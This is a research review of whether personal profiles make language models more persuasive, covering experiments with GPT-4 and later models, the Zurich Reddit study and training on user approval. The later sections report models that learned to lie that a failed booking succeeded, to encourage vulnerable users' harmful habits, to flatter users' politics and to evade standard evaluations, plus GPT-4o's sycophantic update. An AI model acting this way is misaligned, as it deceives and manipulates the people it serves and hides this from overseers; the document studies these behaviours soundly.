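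Text that teaches a model about people is also much harder to isolate than medical text, which has a distinctive vocabulary that a classifier can detect. Novels, news, court judgments and arguments about football all contain information about people's motives and opinions, and a model can learn the link between surnames and ethnicity from almost any of them. A filter strict enough to remove all this would leave little text for learning ordinary language, and one that removed only psychology textbooks and opinion polls might have very little effect on what the model learns about people. Post-training could undo even a successful filter, because users' ratings show what pleases them.

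A model trained after much of its text was filtered out might persuade less simply because it writes worse. Researchers would therefore need a comparison model that had lost the same amount of unrelated text, and would have to check that both models could explain a policy equally clearly. They could then test each model with the reader's own profile, a mismatched profile and no profile. If the filtered model persuaded less than the comparison model even without a profile, the missing aggregate knowledge mattered for persuading people in general. If the reader's own profile also helped the filtered model less, that knowledge was needed to use facts about the individual.

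## Testing whether personal information makes a model more persuasive

A profile can help a model predict a reader's opinions without helping it persuade them. In the clearest test of persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to the same model given their own profile, no profile or a mismatched profile, or to a control group that gets no persuasive message. The researchers then compare how far beliefs or behaviour changed in each group.

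Call the three average effects *own*, *none* and *wrong*. Then

own − none = (own − wrong) + (wrong − none)

The left side is what a persuader gains by giving the model a profile. The first term on the right is the value of having the correct person's details. The second is the effect of tailoring regardless of whether the details are true. This effect can be negative, for example if an instruction to tailor makes a model drop its best general argument for a weaker one aimed at nurses or Texans. An experiment that compares only *own* with *wrong* can therefore find a benefit from personal information even when a generic message would have worked better than either.

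In a conversation, even the model without a profile gets information about the person from what they type, so the experiment measures only what the profile adds to that. A single message written before the person has typed anything gives a cleaner comparison.

### What the 81% figure compares

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States each had a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants argued a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

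The study became known for finding that participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent when the opponent was GPT-4 with the profile than when it was a human without one. The two conditions therefore differed in both the type of opponent and access to the profile.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, relative to a human without a profile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
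| GPT-4 with the profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The effect of the profile on GPT-4 is the first row divided by the second, 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487, or a 48.7% rise in the odds. The confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (*P* = 0.07). The profile may have more than doubled the odds or had no effect, and 150 debates in each group were too few to tell.

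The article originally gave *P* = 0.04 for this contrast and concluded that GPT-4 did significantly better with the profile. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* explaining that the figure came from a calculation error. They now advise caution in attributing the advantage to personalisation rather than to GPT-4's general persuasiveness.

GPT-4's advantage over humans was statistically significant with the profile but not without it. This doesn't show that the profile made the difference, because one result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and another just outside it even when the gap between them is well within chance.

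The 81.2% figure is also easy to misread because it describes odds. Suppose 30% of people would end a debate with a human above some level of agreement. If they debated GPT-4 with the profile instead, odds 81.2% higher would raise that share to 44%. GPT-4 without the profile would raise it to 34%. Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result converted from odds to a probability (1.812 / 2.812), not a second finding. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the profile would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it 60% of the time, with a range from 49% to 69%.

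Opinions moved little in absolute terms. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version with 820 participants, found that opinions moved 0.14 points towards GPT-4 when it had the profile and 0.22 points away from human opponents. More than half of the gap between GPT-4 and the human opponents came from people's views hardening when they debated humans.

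The misreading has spread to other fields. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites the 81.2% and 64.4% figures as evidence that a chatbot can individualise its influence during a conversation. Both figures compare a model with people, so they can't show how much of the influence was individualised.

Other research has the same gap. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's personality-tailored advertisements with human-written ones, and participants preferred the model's 51.1% of the time. The comparison didn't include generic advertisements by the same model, so it can't separate the effect of the tailoring from how well the model writes. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues added the missing comparison to their research on political chatbots. Personalisation had looked like the most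 effective strategy in three experiments in which every participant got personalised answers. A fourth experiment included a group that didn't get them and found no significant difference.

### Experiments with a generic message as the baseline

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports the largest early experiment to use all three versions. It had 8,587 participants, including a control group that read nothing. In July 2023, GPT-4 wrote each of the other participants a message of about 200 words arguing for one of four political positions. Some messages drew on one to nine of the participant's own attributes, such as age, occupation, religion and party. Others drew on false attributes or none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position.

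| Issue | Own details | No details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Adding the participant's own details lowered the effect by 1.37 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The equation above splits this into a gain of 1.71 points from having the right details and a loss of 3.08 points from tailoring itself. Only the 3.08-point loss is statistically distinguishable from zero.

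The results for the NATO messages show why the generic version matters. Messages using the right personal details were 4.66 points more persuasive than those using the wrong ones, a clear difference, but the generic message was more persuasive than either. Researchers who compared only the first two groups would have concluded that personal information made GPT-4 much more persuasive.

Even the 1.71-point estimate may be too high. Every attribute in the "wrong" messages was false, whereas a stranger picked at random would share some attributes with the reader. Using a stranger's real profile would probably reduce persuasion less, so the advantage of using the reader's own would be smaller. The estimate is also less precise than the size of the experiment suggests, because only about 10% of participants got a message with wrong details.

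Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. Extra characteristics hadn't helped in Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues' advertising experiments either. But they found a 70% gain from using a single characteristic, which would add 4.3 points to a generic effect of 6.2. The *P* value in Hackenburg and Margetts' study implies that their results are hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about 0.9 points.

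The findings may differ because Tappin and colleagues had test results, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from its training what would persuade a group such as religious Democrats. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model's picture of such groups may have been inaccurate, or that post-training may have reduced each group to its most common opinion, making the messages seem stereotyped. They also consider the simpler possibility that the best arguments for these positions did not depend on the reader.

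The researchers also gave GPT-4 different instructions for the tailored messages, telling it that it specialised in microtargeting and must not reveal that it had the reader's details. Those instructions could have caused some of the 3.08-point loss.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on politics in school classrooms (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view with a generic message, a message tailored to their demographics and politics, or a six-turn conversation. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. Neither experiment included a version with a mismatched profile.

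The researchers estimate they could detect differences above about 1.5 points. If the generic effect is 3 points, a 70% gain from tailoring would be 2.1 points, which they would probably have noticed. They could easily have missed a gain of 20%, or 0.6 points.

They also compared the text of the generic and tailored messages. The two differed in presentation, but GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily. A model that makes nearly the same argument to everyone can't gain much from knowing how people differ, however accurate its profiles are. Every message opposed the participant's own view, so even the generic ones used one fact about the individual, perhaps the most useful one.

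### Personality and perceived persuasiveness

Earlier results were more favorable to tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals tailored to particular personalities, moral values and outlooks. A typical instruction was to write an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, people often preferred messages that matched their psychology.

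The matching worked for some traits but not others. Extraverts preferred the extraverted advertisements in several sub-studies, and people open to new experience preferred those written for openness. Matching on agreeableness made no difference for iPhone or sneaker advertisements. Exercise messages tailored to whether people focus on achieving gains or avoiding losses had no significant advantage.

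Most of these tests asked participants how effective or persuasive a message was, which doesn't measure whether it changed their minds. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. For example, an extravert may enjoy a phone advertisement about parties without wanting the phone any more than before.

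Matz and colleagues also asked how much people would pay or donate. In one sub-study, for each additional standard deviation of extraversion, people said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted advertisement. But these participants rated several advertisements, which made the contrast between them easy to see. A stricter, preregistered sub-study showed each of 320 people only one version of an iPhone advertisement and one version of a climate speech. Matching still raised perceived effectiveness in both cases, but it did not significantly raise what people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

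All the sub-studies except the last also lacked a generic message. They tested whether a message suits the people it was written for better than it suits others, which is close to the *own* − *wrong* contrast. The last compared personalised advertisements for sneakers and a weekend in Rome with generic ones, and Matz and colleagues count it as further support for personalisation.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. Salvi and colleagues' 2024 version describes this advantage as slight. All these 2024 results come from models that current ones have far surpassed. Their designs remain useful, but the results, whether positive or negative, don't show what a model from late 2026 could do with a profile.

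Hackenburg and Margetts make a similar point about their own null result in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They agree with their critics that it doesn't show personalisation to be ineffective, and they expect advantages to appear with better models or methods. One experiment with GPT-4 and one set of instructions may give only a lower bound on the effect of tailoring.

### Real donations and false profiles

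In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured behaviour and included posts written for a mismatched profile. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, each person saw six short social-media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

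In the first experiment, true personalisation did not significantly increase donations over a generic appeal, while false personalisation reduced them. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalised posts 11.0%. False personalisation did not measurably reduce donations this time, and true personalisation raised them by about a quarter of a cent per post.

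Ratings showed the harm more consistently. In both experiments, participants found the model's falsely personalised posts less persuasive than its generic ones; in the second, the average ratings were 4.55 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of posts written by people did not differ significantly whether the profile was right, wrong or absent. Perhaps the model followed the profile more closely than people did, so readers noticed more when it was wrong.

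The gain in the second experiment is weak evidence of how the profile affected GPT-4.5's persuasiveness. The model's posts were the same in both experiments, and only the human writers changed, from trained behavioural scientists to members of the public who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The donation figures combine human and GPT-4.5 posts, so better tailoring by the human writers could account for some of the gain, although the gain did not differ significantly between the two.

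The posts also competed for the same ten cents. A participant who gave more to one charity had less for the rest, so a personalised post could draw donations away from a generic one without raising the total. This is reasonably similar to a crowded news feed, but a chatbot usually doesn't compete with other messages for the reader's attention.

Yazan and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, in a setting closer to everyday use. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an imaginary city that planned a flood barrier, and showed them experts' advice to set aside a budget for its risks. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them in terms of the person's job, field of study or hobbies, and said openly that it was doing so. The researchers also made its tone either neutral or warm, with praise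 and emojis.

The neutral assistant was less persuasive when it referred to people's backgrounds. Their confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, than when it made no such references. The references did not make the warm assistant less persuasive, but the warm assistant with references was still no more persuasive than the neutral one without them. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, so the differences in confidence did not lead to detectable differences in decisions.

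The references to people's backgrounds made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. The arguments were also fixed, so the model could not use a person's profile to choose a better one. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to put an argument in terms of the reader's background, such as explaining it to a cook in terms of cooking. A persuader who used the profile to decide what to argue might do better.

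### Heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, tested whether a model is more persuasive when it receives signals of a person's attention and mood, which, unlike age and party, change during a conversation. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Participants didn't learn about this until halfway through the session.

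People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). With the signals, the average shift was 0.57 points larger on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Before the researchers disclosed the sensing, participants also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it had the signals.

This effect is larger than any found in the experiments with demographic profiles, but it is weak evidence that the signals themselves were responsible. The 93 conversations came from only 24 people, each of whom contributed up to four, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals. More importantly, the model received the signals together with extra instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply. In the other conversations it had neither.

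The researchers had separated the effects of the signals and the instruction to use them in a small preliminary test. Judges compared replies and looked for adaptation to the person's emotions. They saw it in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, 15.1% with the instruction alone, 2.8% with the signals alone and 7.1% with neither. So the model rarely adapted visibly without both. The test didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone or whether the model had read the emotion correctly.

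The transcripts suggest another explanation. When the chatbot received the signals and instructions, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it did not. It may have persuaded people by replacing some questions with assertions, which it could do without physiological data. An experiment could settle this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate and pupil size. If it persuaded people equally well, the signals would have contributed nothing specific to the person.

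### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Participants in most of these experiments knew they were in a study and had little reason to care about the topic. To avoid both problems, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-controlled accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. People there post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

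Nobody in the forum had consented. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as people including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they posted 1,783 comments, and that the forum's moderators also objected to the researchers moving to personalised messages without a further ethical review.

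eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the researchers apologising for breaking the forum's rules but arguing that the topic's importance justified it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers abandoned the study.

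*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a withdrawn draft, reports that personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%. To personalise a reply, one model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the model that wrote the reply received those guesses. A third kind of reply, from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, earned a delta 9.0% of the time.

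The gap between personalised and generic replies is much smaller than its uncertainty. The draft covers 478 posts, and if the three kinds of reply were about equally common, the 95% range for the difference runs from roughly −7 to +9.5 percentage points. Many of the guessed profiles may also have been wrong, since nobody checked their accuracy.

Even when writing the generic replies, the model had information about the individual, because it had read the whole post, in which the person set out their view and usually their reasons. The comparison therefore tests how much guessed demographics add to the person's own account, and they may well add very little.

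Human comments earned a delta only 2.7% of the time, and the draft emphasises that the AI replies did three to six times better. But the comparison is uneven, because the models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model picked the best, whereas the human figure covers every top-level comment. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because somebody later deleted them. A model that falsely claims to have been a trauma counsellor can also deceive a reader with or without a profile of them, so some of the success may have come from general knowledge rather than personal information, and may be manipulation in the strict sense.

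### Why the results conflict

The type of personal information explains some of the disagreement. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait should work only if the trait matters to the person, so personality and moral values should be more useful than demographics. The better results for personality fit this argument, but those studies also relied more on ratings of the message, and nobody has compared the two kinds of profile in one large experiment that measures changes of mind. However, the estimated gain in Salvi and colleagues' debates came from six demographic facts.

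Those debates were also conversations, while most of the other tests used single messages. Hackenburg and Margetts thought a profile might help more in a conversation, where a model can adjust its arguments as it goes. Argyle and colleagues' experiments can't test this, because GPT-4 had the participants' background information in all its persuasive conversations.

The choice of outcome and baseline matters at least as much. Tailoring tends to look most effective when people rate the messages and the comparison is with a human writer or a message meant for somebody else. It looks least effective when researchers measure belief and compare the tailored message with a good generic one from the same model. The much larger UK experiments, with 76,977 responses, show the same pattern. The second donation experiment is an exception, since it measured behaviour against a generic baseline and still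 found a small gain.

Many of the remaining differences could be chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference between a message and no message takes about 256 people per group. Detecting a 1-point difference between a tailored and a generic message takes about 6,400.

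Most of these experiments were far too small to reliably detect a gain of one point, and when a small study does find a significant gain, chance has probably inflated the estimate. Salvi and colleagues' 48.7% and the large effect of the heart-rate signals both need repeating with many more people before they can be treated as estimates of how much personal information helps.

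## Comparing personal information with training that rewards persuasion or approval

The large UK experiments used one scale to measure the effects of personal information and of several changes to the model, including training that rewards persuasion. Without such a comparison, it is hard to judge whether a small gain from a profile matters.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The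 experiments covered 19 models, from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and 707 positions on subjects from council tax to support for Ukraine.

The researchers randomly varied the model, the persuasion strategy in its instructions and whether it had personal information about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

### Three ways of adding personal information

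In the first experiment, the researchers added the participant's initial rating and their typed reasons for it to the model's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned open models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with information about the participant. In the second and third, they used a reward model to choose between possible replies, and gave it personal information in half of the conversations. For fine-tuning and the reward model, the information also included the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view, and how important they found the issue.

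Across all three methods, personal information added an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. None of the 11 estimates, which cover different methods and kinds of model, reached one point. The gain is probably real, but smaller studies had almost no chance of finding it. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, an experiment would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect it, even after adjusting for their initial opinions.

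A gain of 5% is far smaller than the 70% that Tappin, Rand and other colleagues had found for targeted political advertisements. But the targeted advertisements were compared with a fixed video, while the personalized chatbots were compared with a model that could already respond to what the reader wrote. Most of the chatbots also lacked the advertising researchers' data on which messages work on which people.

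Only the reward model had learned from comparable data. If a lack of such data was the obstacle, personal information should have helped more when a reward model chose the replies. The published estimates of its effect average about 0.7 points with a reward model and 0.4 without one. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

### Training a model on what persuades people

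The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model's weights stayed the same.

The table compares this with the other changes. The last column shows how far the model moved opinion without the change.

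| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Reward model, on two open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, on commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.26 | 8.34 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | about 8.8 |

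Using the reward model to select replies by their predicted effect raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51%. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero.

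*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports nearly the opposite. 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, and every text from a model drew on the reader's profile, so only the training differed between the models. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03. But GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, and much larger experiments have found that GPT-4 changes people's opinions, so the study may have been poor at detecting real effects.

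The comparison between training and personal information also depends on the row of the table. On commercial models, the reward model added 0.63 points, hardly more than personal information did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. The largest difference was between the two versions of GPT-4o. If they share the same underlying model, as the researchers assume, that difference must come mainly from post-training, but OpenAI did not necessarily train the newer version to persuade.

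The reward model used the conversation so far as well as aggregate knowledge to score each reply, so some of its benefit may have come from making better use of what the reader had just written.

### Facts and their accuracy

The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to instruct the model to lead with evidence, especially facts the reader was unlikely to know. Hackenburg and colleagues measured *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

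The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. Telling a model to cite studies and experts also changes its tone, so some of the effect may come from sounding authoritative.

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Overall, this version's claims were 12.5 percentage points less accurate than those of the August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points.

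The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told the largest Llama model that it could invent evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model asked for many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material.

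The researchers also estimated how far someone could shift opinion by combining the best model, instructions, training and use of personal information. They used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

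This is some of the best evidence for the general-knowledge version of the claim. False claims that persuade no better than true ones can still mislead people. The experiments did not measure how much of the change in opinion came from false claims, so it is unclear how much was manipulation.

### What the models knew without a profile

Participants in the groups without personalisation still typed about five to seven messages each. Many probably gave their opinion and their reasons early on, and personalisation in the first experiment supplied only that information.

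Models without a participant's profile may have learned some of the same information through conversation. In the third experiment, participants talking to the GPT models wrote fewer messages when the model had their profile, under all eight strategies. When the strategy was to appeal to the reader's moral values, for example, they wrote an average of 5.6 messages instead of 6.3. Perhaps the model asked fewer questions because it already had some of the answers.

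The gain of only 0.43 points is therefore evidence against the profile version of the claim, at least for political opinions, but it provides little evidence about the inference version.

The profiles recorded no debts, illnesses or family troubles, and nothing about which arguments had worked on the person before. But they did include the person's opinion on the issue under discussion and their reasons for it, which is the kind of directly relevant information that helped most in the prediction studies. If that adds only half a point, knowing someone's hobbies is unlikely to add much more. A profile might still be far more useful to a model trying to influence a personal decision, such as whether to take out a loan, but the experiments didn't test that.

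Single messages avoid this overlap between profile and conversation, and the first and third experiments included generic and personalised messages of about 200 words. But each group had only about 750 people in the first experiment and 460 in the third, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than two or three points.

### Why conversations persuade more than single messages

A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a single message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these as gains of 41% and 52% over the single messages' effects of 6.1 and 6.9 points, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Conversations may be more persuasive because the model adapts to the reader, for instance by answering an objection, or because the reader receives more material, since the model writes about seven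 or eight messages instead of one.

Additional facts can explain some of the advantage of conversations over single messages, but probably not all of it. In the third experiment, conversations contained about nine claims on average. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for 2.8 points of GPT-4.5's 3.60-point advantage, or less if its single messages also contained claims, as they presumably did. In the part of the first experiment that used only GPT-4o, conversations contained about three claims, which would account for 0.9 points of its 2.94-point advantage. These estimates are rough because they assume that every claim is equally persuasive.

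The rest may come from adaptation, or from the time and attention that a conversation requires. The results for different strategies suggest that elaborate adaptation wasn't the reason. *Deep canvassing*, in which the model first draws out the reader's views and reflects them back, was 1.5 points less persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. *Moral reframing*, in which the model finds out what the reader values and argues in those terms, was 0.8 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. These two strategies depend most on learning about the individual, and they did worst. Simpler kinds of adaptation, such as answering the reader's questions, occur under any strategy and may still matter.

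Researchers could test this by showing each participant the model's side of a conversation with someone else who started with the same opinion. The replies would have the same length and number of facts, but they would not be tailored to the participant. This control would serve the same purpose as a mismatched profile.

Any extra effect of conversation over a single message may also fade. A month after the first experiment, people who had talked with GPT-4o still differed from the control group by 3.17 points, and people who had read a single message from it differed by 3.00 points.

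### Seven newer models

Factual instructions did not succeed with every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4) on 19,145 people. The models discussed two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants.

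In the first of two experiments, which used four of the models, a conversation raised support for the lower fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. These figures count people who support the policy, so they are not comparable with the points on the UK scale. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 18.8. The researchers did not vary what the models knew about participants, so the differences between models came from their size and training.

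They also reused the factual instructions from the UK experiments, word for word. They conclude from both experiments that the instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less so. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 points with a plain instruction to 12.7 with the factual one. The gains for Claude and Grok were under a point, well within what chance could produce. Adding facts therefore does not reliably make a model more persuasive, and a result for one company's model may not hold for another's.

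The median participant in the first experiment typed only 68 words, compared with the chatbot's 614, so if the models were adapting to individuals, they had little information to use.

### Training a model on users' approval

In all these experiments, a researcher told the model to persuade. The chatbots in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues complied in every conversation, so an operator who wants a persuasive model may need only to ask for one. In the training version of the claim, no one has to ask, because the model's motive to persuade comes from the training reward.

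Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They began with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers turned the best and worst ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, trained the model to produce more of what the users liked, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

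They tried four settings in which good behaviour can earn bad ratings:

- **Booking.** A user asks the model to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Therapy.** A user wants support for a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
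- **Politics.** A user's question reveals their opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only a small share of vulnerable users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each user's background, which implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that everyone else made their own decisions.

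Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one example, the model gave opposite advice to two users who had almost identical backgrounds and differed mainly in character traits. The effect also appeared when details other than gullibility distinguished the vulnerable users.

The manipulation required both the training and a clue in the context that the user was vulnerable. Before the training, the model behaved acceptably in the therapy setting even when the clue was present. After it, the model still behaved well with users whose context lacked the clue. The model had learned in training to encourage this kind of person, and it used the clue to identify them.

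### When targeting earns more approval

A simplified example shows why training produces such a policy. Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice and disapprove of encouragement, and vulnerable users do the reverse. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone good advice wins approval from 98%, and encouraging everyone wins it from 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can win approval from all users, but only by manipulating the vulnerable ones with encouragement.

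Targeting increases a model's reward only if the clue is reliable enough. With these rewards, a model should encourage a user only if that user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. The initial odds are 2 to 98, so by Bayes' rule a clue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. The simulated backgrounds came close to this because Claude wrote them to reveal the trait. Few remarks in ordinary conversation are that revealing, but six independent clues that each double the odds would be enough, and a long conversation or a stored memory could contain that many. The threshold also falls if users who aren't vulnerable rarely give a thumbs-down.

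Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular *annotator*, a person paid by the developer to rate replies, who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's rating comes with that user's own messages, and possibly a stored memory or profile of them, so a model can learn which tricks work on which people. Training on annotators' ratings therefore tends to produce manipulation that relies on general knowledge of people, while training on users' ratings can also produce manipulation targeted at particular users. The exception is when annotators rate their own conversations with the model, because their messages reveal something about them.

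Targeted manipulation is also hard to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests didn't contain the clues that triggered the manipulation. An evaluator who averages results over all users, or tests only with an empty context, could miss the problem.

The researchers tried two remedies during training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking but taught it to discourage the user from travelling, which is harder to notice.

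The model's written reasoning was not a safeguard either. When a trained model could reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's main weakness is that all its ratings came from simulated users. Real users are less consistent, and their vulnerabilities are less obvious. The models were also small, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results. The experiment shows that ordinary training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it has done so in a commercial product.

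### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a widely used product did become sycophantic after training on users' approval. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

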